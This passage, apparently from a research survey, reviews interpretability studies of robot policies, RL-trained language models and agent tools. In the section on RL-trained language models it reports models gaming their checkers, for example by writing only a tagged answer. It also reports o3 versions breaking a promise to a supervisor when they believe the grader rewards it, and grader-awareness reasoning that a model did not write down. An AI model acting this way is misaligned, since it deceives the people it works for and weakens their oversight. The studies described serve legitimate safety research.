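To find out whether OpenVLA acts through the decision features, Ahmed and colleagues fixed one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value and let the robot run on the unseen task, from six to eight starting positions per suite. They measured the share of time steps in which the action went the way the name predicts. These are six of their 14 tests:

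| Suite | Concept | Normal | Feature held on | Random direction | Arm displaced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Up | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 22 cm |
| Goal | +y | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 20 cm |
| Spatial | −y | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 5 cm |
| Goal | Turn | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.18 | not measured |
| Spatial | Down | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 10 cm |
| Object | Down | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 10 cm |

In 12 of the 14 tests, the share rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. The two failures both involved moving down, and holding all the features named for that concept on at once raised the share to 1.00. One feature did about as well as a direction fitted to the labels, even though the autoencoder was trained without labels. Where no feature's name had held for a concept, Ahmed and colleagues used the best match from the naming stage, so some of the names tested had not passed every check. The experiment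 also used an abnormal value, 1.5 times the recorded maximum. It shows that the direction can control the arm, but not how much the policy relies on it in ordinary runs.

In π0.5, the same test moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Keeping a feature named for +x movement switched on cut the share of steps with that movement from 0.36 to 0.06, while random features gave 0.48. Ahmed and colleagues computed the activation direction that most increases the movement. All nine named features they checked pointed slightly against this direction, as did four probes trained with labels. Switching on a feature that pointed along it, which had been labelled −x with low precision, raised the share to 1.00 and reduced task success from 100% to zero.

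They argue that the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes decisions. Flow matching may explain this, though they didn't test it. The action expert predicts how far the unfinished chunk still has to move, so strengthening a feature that represents the chunk as already pointing towards +x could make the expert push less in that direction. Whatever the cause, a feature that accurately predicts an action can be the wrong one to use for producing it.

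### The failure alarm

The alarm uses the same named features. For each one, MIND records whether it is on, what share of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames it was on, and how often it has recently switched. A linear model turns these numbers into a failure score, and the alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for three frames. Ahmed and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of the successful training episodes would trigger the alarm.

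MIND was compared with a similar monitor that reads the whole activation, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. On π0.5 in simulation, MIND scored 0.991 and the other monitor 0.988, a tie given the uncertainty. MIND caught 99% of the 77 failures, and the other monitor caught 95%. MIND's median alarm came 10 steps after things went wrong, compared with 25 for the other monitor. MIND raised false alarms in 3% of the 88 successful episodes and the other monitor in 6%, but this apparent halving comes from a difference of about two episodes (three against five).

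MIND's main advantage is that its score splits exactly into one contribution per feature, as in logit attribution. If the feature for closing the gripper is on while the one for being near the bowl has stayed off, the alarm can show that the policy decided to close too early, whereas an observer would see only a missed bowl. A small language model writes this explanation from the record of features, but it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same record. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which doesn't distinguish some kinds of failure.

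The alarm was much less reliable on a physical arm, where its AUROC was 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, and both intervals included chance. Operators stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, so the monitor had little data to learn from. The best alternative version, which averaged several monitors, caught 8 of 11 failures on the first task, with one false alarm in 8 successes.

Choosing a robot's actions to increase a feature that correlates with success doesn't necessarily improve its performance. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a test on another robot policy, Octo-Base, in which a program chose among candidate actions by a reward computed from autoencoder features. The chosen actions had much higher reward than random choices, but the robot didn't succeed more often.

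### Memorised or general?

Ahmed and colleagues argue that Swann and colleagues found a high share of memorised features because of their method, which averaged all the tokens and relied on a person to name the features. Ahmed and colleagues say that an autoencoder trained on separate tokens, with feature names tested on new episodes, finds many general features.

Averaging could plausibly have this effect. A time step in π0.5 has up to 768 image tokens and a few dozen others. If a feature adds a vector of length 8 at one token, the average moves by only about 0.01, but if it adds the same vector at every patch, the vector keeps its full length. The average therefore reflects properties of the whole picture, such as which kitchen the robot is in, more than local ones, such as whether the gripper is touching a handle. Grant and colleagues' result with the action tokens also shows that averaging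 destroys something π0.5 needs, although they measured success, not generality.

Swann and colleagues argue on their project page that averaging makes sense because the natural unit for a robot is the time step, which spans many tokens. Averaging also saved storage, since keeping every token separate would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for one layer on 2,000 DROID episodes. They trained some autoencoders on less heavily averaged tokens and found the features promising but generally harder to interpret. Averaging didn't remove all general features, since the two that steered the arm came from averaged activations.

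MIND did not test its explanation directly, since none of its ablations substitutes an autoencoder trained on averaged tokens. The two studies also differ in dictionary size, layers, the source of the episodes and, most importantly, what they count. In OpenVLA, at most 59 of MIND's 16,384 features, or 0.4%, kept their names at new starting positions. Swann and colleagues classed 42 of 9,389 as general, also 0.4%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because MIND counts only features that match a prepared concept at particular tokens, but they don't support the idea that most features become general once the tokens are separate. MIND's unseen task is also easier than it sounds in two of the three suites, Spatial and Object, because all ten tasks in each suite share one scene.

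Swann and colleagues' classifier can mislabel general features as memorised. Feature 1939 is active in 73% of LIBERO episodes, always within the first 20 time steps, when the arm is in its starting position. They acknowledge that this feature is general, but because it switches on only once per episode, the LIBERO formula gives it a 0.27 probability of being general, and it is classified as memorised. Even a feature that fires once in every episode scores only about 0.38 by this formula unless it is unusually strong.

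The DROID classifier has different weights and would give feature 1939 a probability of 0.64, making it general. Part of the difference between LIBERO and DROID in the table of memorised features may therefore come from the classifiers, which weakens the conclusion that more varied training data produces more general features. Under the DROID formula, a feature that fires once per episode must appear in about 44% of episodes to count as general. A feature that responded to towels wherever they appeared would probably be misclassified as memorised, because most episodes contain no towel. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses all four measures, with three more, to sort the features of VLAs and of models that also predict future images.

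MIND's evidence that some features generalise is stronger than the evidence that nearly all are memorised, because the names it gave features had to hold on new episodes and most of the features it tested in OpenVLA could move the arm as predicted. Its claim that averaging caused the earlier result is still a guess. The policies' behaviour, such as their failures when someone moves an object, is better evidence that the policies themselves memorise than the percentages of memorised features are. A policy could have a general feature for "gripper above the object" and still reach for where the object stood in the demonstrations.

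An experiment could settle the argument about averaging by training two autoencoders of the same size on the same π0.5 activations, one on averages and one on separate tokens, and then applying the four measures and MIND's naming rule to each.

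## Language models trained with reinforcement learning

Language models are better than the cloned robot policies for studying what reinforcement learning adds to a network, because developers can save copies of them before, during and after this training. Language models are also the most widely used transformer agents today, as chat assistants and as agents that write code, run commands and search the web.

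For a language model trained with reinforcement learning, each action is a token, and the observation is the text so far: the user's request, the model's own earlier words and anything its tools have returned. A coding agent might write a command, read the error message that the surrounding program adds to its context, and write another command. Interpretability tools are easier to apply to this kind of agent than to one that plays games or controls a robot. TransformerLens can load a published model by name, researchers don't have to build new input and output layers, and each logit corresponds to a word or part of a word. Researchers can also test a slightly different situation by editing a sentence.

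The main obstacle is that companies keep the weights of their strongest models private. Outside researchers therefore mostly study small open models, and most evidence about the internals of the large ones comes from the companies.

### How rewards change the network

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model's score becomes the reward. For mathematics and code, a program can supply the reward instead by checking the answer or running tests. During training, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model or program scores them, and an update makes the tokens of the higher-scoring answers more probable.

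Much open research uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a relative of PPO that needs no value network. It compares each answer with the others to the same prompt:

advantage of answer i = (reward of i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes eight answers to a prompt, two are correct, and each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO can therefore only reinforce answers that the model already sometimes produces. Every token in an answer also gets the same advantage, so if the correct answers put each step in its own paragraph, paragraph breaks become more probable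 too.

### The first comparisons

In a 2023 post on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, a researcher took a version of GPT-2 that writes film reviews and used RLHF to make it write only negative ones. The researcher then loaded the original and tuned networks into TransformerLens and compared them layer by layer, using an adapted version of Nanda's GPT-2 notebook. Copying activations from the tuned network into the original showed which activations were enough to recreate some of the new behaviour. The post was meant to teach the process rather than establish findings, but it was an early attempt at the kind of RLHF study on Nanda's list.

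Activation patching can also copy activations between the original and tuned networks, instead of between two inputs to one network. This can work because the tuned network starts as a copy of the original, so a direction in one residual stream probably still means roughly the same thing in the other. Directions in two networks trained separately from scratch would not correspond in this way.

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023) defines a model's learned feedback patterns as the changes in its activations that tuning caused and that make its outputs score better. The definition requires an effect on the score because training can also shift activations in ways that don't affect it.

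### One dictionary for thirteen versions of a model

Sparse autoencoders are awkward for comparing networks, because each one numbers its features arbitrarily. Feature 500 in an autoencoder for the original model has nothing to do with feature 500 in an autoencoder for the tuned one. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, pooled activations from the original model and all its saved versions and trained one autoencoder on the pool. They then applied it unchanged to every version, so each feature kept the same direction throughout, and computed

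drift of a feature = average strength after training − average strength before

The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. It was trained on mathematics problems with GRPO for 600 steps and saved every 50, which gave 13 versions including the original. An answer earned a reward only if it was correct and appeared inside an answer tag or a box. The autoencoder at layer 27 had 12,288 features and kept the 32 strongest for each activation.

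Roughly ten features accounted for most of the change. The features that grew respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps, while those that shrank respond to linking phrases and to the objects and units in the problem. The largest drift at layer 27 was more than four times the largest at layer 6. About 86% of the total growth took place in the first 50 steps.

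The reward explains much of this, since a correct answer outside the tag earned nothing. Du and colleagues marked each solution both strictly, following the reward, and leniently, accepting a correct answer in any format. They also added the directions of the growing features to the original model's residual stream at layer 27 to see whether this reproduced the effect of training.

| Model | Correct, strict | Correct, lenient | Uses the answer format |
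|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original, steered at strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Original, steered at strength 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The original model did about as well as the trained one when steered at strength 10, and random directions gave no such peak. Du and colleagues say steering recovers around 80% of the gain from training. These figures give more than 100% under strict marking, but the difference between 19.2% and 17.5% is well within the error. Most of the gain from training came from correct answers that the checker could now find. Under lenient marking, training improved the score by only 3.3 points.

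They also sampled a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 29 problems that it got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, its attempts succeeded 23.5% of the time on average, and it solved every problem at least once within 64 attempts. These early successes are likely given how GRPO works, and a few may be lucky guesses because the problems have short numerical answers. The result still supports the view that short training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable.

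A further 2,000 steps of training raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues found a small set of features that matters for arithmetic. Removing it from the trained model cut lenient accuracy on school-level problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. But holding the arithmetic features at a fixed strength in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had added. These features stay active while the trained model writes but fade in the original, so holding them at a fixed strength is probably a poor imitation of what training did.

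In one heavily trained version, the average solution to a training problem shrank from 205 tokens to 9, because the model had learned to satisfy the checker by writing only the answer inside its tag. It still wrote out normal solutions to new problems.

### Does the shared dictionary fit every version?

The comparison assumes that the dictionary describes the trained model as well as it describes the original. If reinforcement learning created a direction that the dictionary lacks, its activity would end up in the reconstruction error or be spread over unrelated features, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that nothing new had appeared. This risk is greatest for a dictionary trained only on the original model. Pooling data from both models reduces the risk, but a new feature that rarely fires would still have little influence on the dictionary.

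Du and colleagues found that the autoencoder failed to explain 52.1% of the variance for the original version and 53.9% for the final version. The small rise is reassuring, but more than half of the variance is unexplained in both cases, so a new feature could easily be in that part. They also report that 32 features stayed active throughout training, but the autoencoder's design guarantees that. A synthetic test with features known in advance was meant to settle whether reinforcement learning can create new ones, but they report no results from it.

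Another weakness is that the autoencoder was trained on activations at the last token of each prompt, then used to label features on generated tokens. The end of the prompt is a sensible place to compare versions of the model, because all of them have read the same text. But generated tokens are a different kind of input, and the autoencoder may fit them less well.

The broad pattern was more consistent than the individual features. When Du and colleagues compared GRPO with REINFORCE, the lists of most-suppressed features overlapped by 0.61, where 1 means identical lists, but those of most-amplified features overlapped by only 0.28. Sparse autoencoders of other designs found amplified directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. The amplified features were also of similar kinds in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the ablations in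 those models were inconclusive.

### Attention heads that come and go

Comparing attention heads needs no shared dictionary, because head 5 of layer 20 is the same component before and after training. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, mapped the circuit a model uses when it starts to solve a problem, then looked for heads that belonged to the trained model's circuit but not the original's. Patching every connection between components separately would take too long, so they estimated each connection's effect:

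score of the link from u to v = (u's clean output − u's corrupted output) · (average gradient at v's input)

The gradient measures how much a small change at v affects the final output, averaged over several points between the corrupted and clean runs. The circuit includes only the highest-scoring links.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same mathematics dataset with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and mapped the model's circuits every 100 steps. Supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning on written solutions, added many attention heads to the circuit. About half of them had appeared by step 100, and most stayed. GRPO added few heads, which came and went as the reward rose and fell, and the circuit at step 2,500 contained only one new head. Since both runs started from the same network, the results suggest that cloning and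 reward learning change circuits differently. Park and colleagues interpret the turnover under GRPO as a search for useful heads. Some of it could also come from the cutoff score for including a head in the circuit, since a head close to the cutoff can enter or leave after a tiny change.

It is less clear what the new heads do. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, switching off a group of new heads lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, switching off new heads in the same way raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

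The heads that appeared under GRPO gave similarly mixed results. The original model scored 56% on the MATH benchmark. Making these heads 1.3 times as strong raised the score to 60%, and halving their strength raised it to 63%. If the heads simply helped with such problems, halving their strength should have lowered the score. On AIME, it did reduce the number of correct answers, from four to one.

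With these prompts, the method may also score a head highly because it helps produce a style of writing. The clean and corrupted runs differ in how the answer begins, for example "Okay, so I have this problem" for a reasoning model and "To determine the molecular" for an ordinary one. Park and colleagues' study and the study of autoencoder features both found that GRPO makes small changes and mostly reuses what is already in the model, but both used models of at most 7 billion parameters and concentrated on mathematics.

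### A habit or a model of the grader?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can also learn a habit, such as putting its answer in a tag, without representing anything about who checks it. Habit and reward-seeking are hard to tell apart in training, where both earn the reward. They can be distinguished by changing the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards, because only reward-seeking behavior would change in response.

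Højmark and colleagues therefore changed those beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then face a coding task that they can finish only by breaking a promise the model has made to a supervisor. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because models often recognise that as a test.

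They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grows from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log odds. Later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers on 14 coding evaluations with neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Their preferences between other authorities changed much less. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please a particular authority, and the method identified the right one each time on short programming tasks. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the earlier o3 more honest, perhaps because they mention honesty so often.

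These results show that the later model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, but they don't show where in the network this happens. Højmark and colleagues summarise Anthropic's evidence from model internals. A monitor applied to the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes could distinguish environments where cheating was easier from those where it was harder, and the distinction grew during training. Steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

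The steering result matters most because it suggests that the network uses this representation. However, steering could also lower reward by damaging the network more generally, and a control that steers with a random vector of the same size would help to rule this out. The internal and behavioural evidence come from different models, so neither directly confirms the other.

The two model copies in Højmark and colleagues' method would suit activation patching well because they receive the same task and differ only by a small update that gives them opposite beliefs. A researcher could copy activations from one into the other, layer by layer, until the choice about the promise flips. Anyone with enough computing power could try this on gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public.

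### Translating activations into sentences

A researcher using probes must choose a concept in advance, and one using sparse autoencoders must interpret thousands of features. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders instead describe a model's activations in text. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), groups such methods with the logit lens, which also translates a middle layer into words but produces only a ranking of single tokens.

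The tool consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a short text z about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to produce h again.
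3. Both train to reduce the squared error ‖h − reconstruction‖².

The verbaliser, a tool for studying language models trained with reinforcement learning, is itself trained this way. Its reward is the negative reconstruction error, which does not require the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries of ordinary text, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting away from normal language. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance after training on the summaries and 60–80% after full training.

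These descriptions can show how a model's choice develops. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model wrote any of it, and they suggested that the model had decided the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. During an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the descriptions also showed reasoning about grading that the model had not written down.

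The researchers can test a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's residual stream. When the added difference was strong enough, the model no longer rhymed with "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

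The tool's main fault is that its descriptions include made-up details. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, it may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens. Claims about what a model suspects are harder to check, because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, the descriptions mention a test on 26% of problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the mentions became less frequent, as expected if the tool is detecting something real.

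An agent's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so reading a paragraph for each token isn't practical. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson describe preliminary work on sparse autoencoders that average activations over a whole turn. This would give a much shorter record of a long task, but, as with robot policies, averaging could hide brief but important events.

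In December 2026, a year after Google DeepMind announced a similar change, Anthropic's interpretability team turned away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) attributes the change partly to the difficulty of a complete account and partly to the need to investigate real misbehaviour. Lindsey also expects a model's written reasoning to become a poorer guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

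Turning activations into text is one of the approaches the team now favours, and monitors that Anthropic runs in production draw on it. Barez and colleagues warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can create false confidence, and a fluent paragraph with an invented detail seems especially likely to do so. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

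## What the cases share and where language-model tools fall short

The seven cases range from a one-layer network to language models whose developers don't publish their size. The table lists a finding as confirmed by intervention if changing the proposed mechanism changed the agent's behaviour as expected.

| Agent | Training signal | Size | Main methods | Did an intervention confirm the finding? | How much of the decision is explained |
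|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoider | Recorded actions, with target returns | 1 layer | Logit attribution, ablation, reading the weights | Yes, in hand-picked moments | Most of why it stops at a ball, but not why it steps onto the goal |
| MemoryDT | Recorded actions, with target returns | 3 layers, over 1 million parameters | Activation patching, analysis of the embeddings | Yes, for one decision on a fixed route | How it stores the object, but not how it works out the turn |
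| Rule-guesser and maze solvers | Imitation, then policy gradients for the rule-guesser only | 6 layers in the main networks | Sparse autoencoders | Only in the mazes | Where the maze networks store connections; nothing causal about the rules |
| Leela's chess network | Results of tree searches in self-play games | 109 million parameters | Activation patching, probes, an adapted logit lens | Yes, in puzzles | Part of its look-ahead, mostly along one line of play |
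| VPT | Imitation, then rewards | 250 million parameters | Attention maps, ablation, steering | Partly, since the edits also damaged other skills | What some heads attend to |
| Robot models | Imitation | 450 million to 7 billion parameters | Sparse autoencoders, steering, patching | Yes in OpenVLA, mixed in π0.5 | Directions that move the arm, but not how the policy picks a movement |
| Language models after reinforcement learning | Imitation of text, then rewards | 1.5 billion parameters and up | Sparse autoencoders, circuit comparison, changed beliefs | Partly | Some of what short training on mathematics adds |

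*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. None of the seven cases allows predictions on arbitrary inputs. MemoryDT comes closest, because Bloom and Bailey predicted which extra objects would fool the network before testing them. The explanations get less detailed as the agents get larger, but the larger agents also process camera images, produce continuous movements or act for thousands of steps, and each of these causes problems for tools built for text.

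### Encodings

A language model's input consists of units that people can read, but the designer of a game-playing agent has to choose the units, and that choice affects what a researcher can find. Joseph Bloom's obstacle avoider stays away from walls largely because MiniGrid encodes the colour grey as a high number. Leela's encoding, with one token per square, helped Jenner and colleagues look for future moves square by square.

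Agents that work in text have the same problem. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it used live websites. At each step the model received a list of the actions available on the page, and in 32.6% of 2,071 steps it chose one that wasn't on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these invalid choices with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. Steering along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of them but spoiled 7% of the valid actions. When the researchers replaced the list's JSON format with a numbered list, without changing the task, the probes got much worse and the steering lost much of its effect, so the direction had partly captured the layout of the list.

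One remedy is to train the same agent on two encodings and trust only findings that appear in both. Mathew and colleagues have trained agents for the Game of Hidden Rules with feature-based and object-based encodings. Tan and colleagues applied their autoencoder to a single agent with a single token format, so this comparison has not yet been made.

### Matched pairs of situations

In a grid world, a researcher can make a matched pair for activation patching by swapping a key for a ball. Aghzal and colleagues found no good equivalent for an agent on a website, because its valid and invented actions came from different pages, tasks and histories. They tried removing the agent's chosen action from its list of available actions, but the agent then invented an action in only 38% of cases and otherwise picked another from the list.

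They also scrambled the whole list with random noise. This changed the agent's choice only when the list was its sole source of information. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from its record of past actions. An experiment that corrupts one fixed part of the input would therefore give different results from one step to the next, even on the same task.

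Edited situations can also be unlike anything in training. Bloom and Bailey's views with three instructions were deliberately unnatural, which makes them useful for testing how to fool the network but less useful for understanding its ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues reduced this problem by making tiny changes to chess positions and using a weaker network to pick the useful ones. That method needs a weaker version of the agent and a program that can generate legal variations, and web agents lack at least the program.

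Robot models offer an easier route because they receive an instruction in words. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) took 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations and changed only the instruction, keeping the camera images fixed. They replaced words with synonyms or broader terms ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions such as left and right, named objects that weren't there, or deleted the instruction. π0.5 and the robot model GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to reversed directions and empty instructions, but comparatively little to rephrasing or absent objects. Pairs of original and changed instructions are useful for finding where language enters the computation, but they can't show how the policy responds to a difference in the scene, such as an object that has moved.

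### Single actions and whole episodes

Most of the tests in the seven cases, including the obstacle avoider's ablations, MemoryDT's decoys and Leela's patching, measure a change in the network's preference for an action at one moment. Small changes can add up over an episode. If an ablation changes one action in a hundred, independently at each step, a 300-step episode has about a 95% chance of containing at least one changed action (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But a changed action may have little effect on the outcome if the agent corrects it later.

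Researchers may also need to look earlier than the action itself. In the web agent, the signal that predicted an invented action was already present at the end of the prompt and grew stronger as the model began to write. Aghzal and colleagues suspect that an agent may commit to a strategy gradually, over several steps. If so, a researcher who patches only the token where the mistake appears would be studying how the agent carries out a decision it had already made.

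Grant and colleagues scored whole episodes most extensively, with more than 420,000 runs across six robot policies. Complete runs can also expose failures that a single prediction would hide. When the researchers put "do not" in front of an instruction, π0.5 still carried out the forbidden task in 29 of 30 runs. A probe on the same family of models could distinguish the kinds of prompt with over 99% accuracy, so the information was present in the policy but mostly didn't affect its actions. An intervention can also change an arm's path without changing whether it succeeds, so it seems best to record both the success rate and some measure of the path.

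### Interventions in a closed loop

Once an altered agent acts, it sees something the original never saw. Aghzal and colleagues found that their paired runs diverged after a single step, so copying an activation from step 5 of one run into step 5 of the other no longer compares the same situation. Replaying a fixed recording, as Jucys and colleagues did with VPT, avoids this problem, but the altered agent's actions then have no effect on what it sees next.

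Grant and colleagues let the runs diverge when they injected one task's activations into another. They stopped injecting if the run outlasted the recording, which happened in fewer than 5% of the episodes. Because the arm might reach for an object at different times in the two tasks, they also matched the recordings by phase of movement. The arm still followed the task the activations came from 94.4% of the time, close to the original 99.6%. Random vectors of the same size produced only chance-level agreement, which rules out that any large disturbance would have had this effect.

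Another approach is to make the environment part of the network. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, trains a neural network to simulate CoinRun with the agent playing inside it. Gradients can then pass through both the simulated game and the agent, so a researcher can trace an action back to its causes. The accuracy of this tracing depends on the simulator, and a simulator trained on the agent's normal play may be least accurate in the unusual situations that matter most.

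### Parts that don't fit the tools

The usual language-model tools assume that the residual stream is a plain sum and that the model ends with a logit for every action. Leela's normalisation means its residual stream is not a plain sum, so *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* needed its own version of the logit lens. π0.5 has no action logits, and VPT's image layers have no counterpart in a GPT-style model.

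Without logits to measure, Wulff and Cangelosi used the flow-matching error, the squared difference between the movement direction the network predicts and the correct one. Patching every layer is slow, so they started with attribution patching, a simpler form of the gradient estimate that Park and colleagues used on language models. It takes the gradient only at the corrupted run, which treats the network as linear. Suppose the score is the square of an activation that goes from 0 in the corrupted run to 1 in the clean run. The true effect is 1, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Averaging the gradient over several points, as Park and colleagues did, helps with this problem. The attribution patching estimates closely tracked real activation patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. For an unfamiliar architecture, it is safer to check a sample of the estimates against real patching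 before relying on them.

The GR00T case also shows that comparing activations isn't enough. Reversing a direction given in the model's instruction had some of the largest effects on its actions but barely changed the overall pattern of its activations.

Some apparent differences between robot models come from how researchers edit them. Grant and colleagues found that averaging the action tokens before the autoencoder, which ruined π0.5's performance, also cut the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT from 80% to 7%. In X-VLA, another robot model, it raised the rate from 51% to 80%. The drop in OpenVLA-OFT disappeared when they wrote the result back as a residual instead of replacing the activation.

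### Shared agents, autoencoders and benchmarks

Researchers can download GPT-2 and autoencoders for its layers, and compare their results with published circuits. Much less is available for agents. Exceptions include the 140 versions of VPT in *MultiSTEVE-1s* and Grant and colleagues' Action Atlas, which has over 520 autoencoders for five robot models, 79 named concepts and more than 10,000 videos.

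Autoencoders trained on ordinary text may not explain an agent's decisions well. Aghzal and colleagues applied one to the part of the web agent's input that lists the available actions. The features that best separated invented from valid actions mostly promoted words unrelated to the behaviour. They tested only one layer, so the result doesn't show that text-trained autoencoders always fail on agents.

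Aghzal and colleagues say there are no interpretability benchmarks for agents. Such a benchmark would need an environment, a range of episodes, and a known answer to what caused each failure, which is the hard part. Sharkey and colleagues discuss "model organisms", networks that researchers build to have a particular property, as a way to check explanations. Examples include the language models that Højmark and colleagues trained to please a chosen authority and, on a small scale, the Frozen Lake network trained on a known mixture of moves.

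### Value functions and training over time

In 2020, *Understanding RL Vision* relied mainly on the value function to study the CoinRun agent and its failures, which occurred in about one level in 200. Little of the later work on transformers takes this approach, partly because of the agents studied. The decision transformers and most of the robot models learn by imitation and have no value function, and GRPO doesn't need one. Leela has a value head, but nearly all the experiments on Leela concern its policy.

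Studies of how models change during training have mostly used language models, such as the 13 saved versions that Du and colleagues compared. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* (Redman, 2026) treats agents on standard benchmark tasks as control systems and fits linear control models to their behaviour. Redman finds that properties such as stability and controllability change during training. This method gives a compact record of how behaviour changes, but doesn't identify which parts of the network are responsible.

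In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda wrote that he was particularly interested in how the policy and value networks interact during policy gradient training. Nearly four years later, nobody seems to have published a circuit-level answer for a transformer agent.

### The Sokoban agent

Researchers have explained planning most fully in an agent that isn't a transformer. The agent, called DRC, is a recurrent network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. DRC keeps a set of numbers for every square of the board and runs its three layers three times before each move. It learned by trial and error, without a model of the game or a search program.

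Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained small linear probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the probes' outputs formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for the first five steps, the routes became more accurate, as expected if it was using the time to plan.

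They then edited the plans in levels they built with a short and a long route, adding the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. Edits in the last layer succeeded in 98.8% of cases for the agent's own path and 80.6% for a box's path, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors of similar size. Most of the transformer studies lack closed-loop tests like these, scored on whole episodes.

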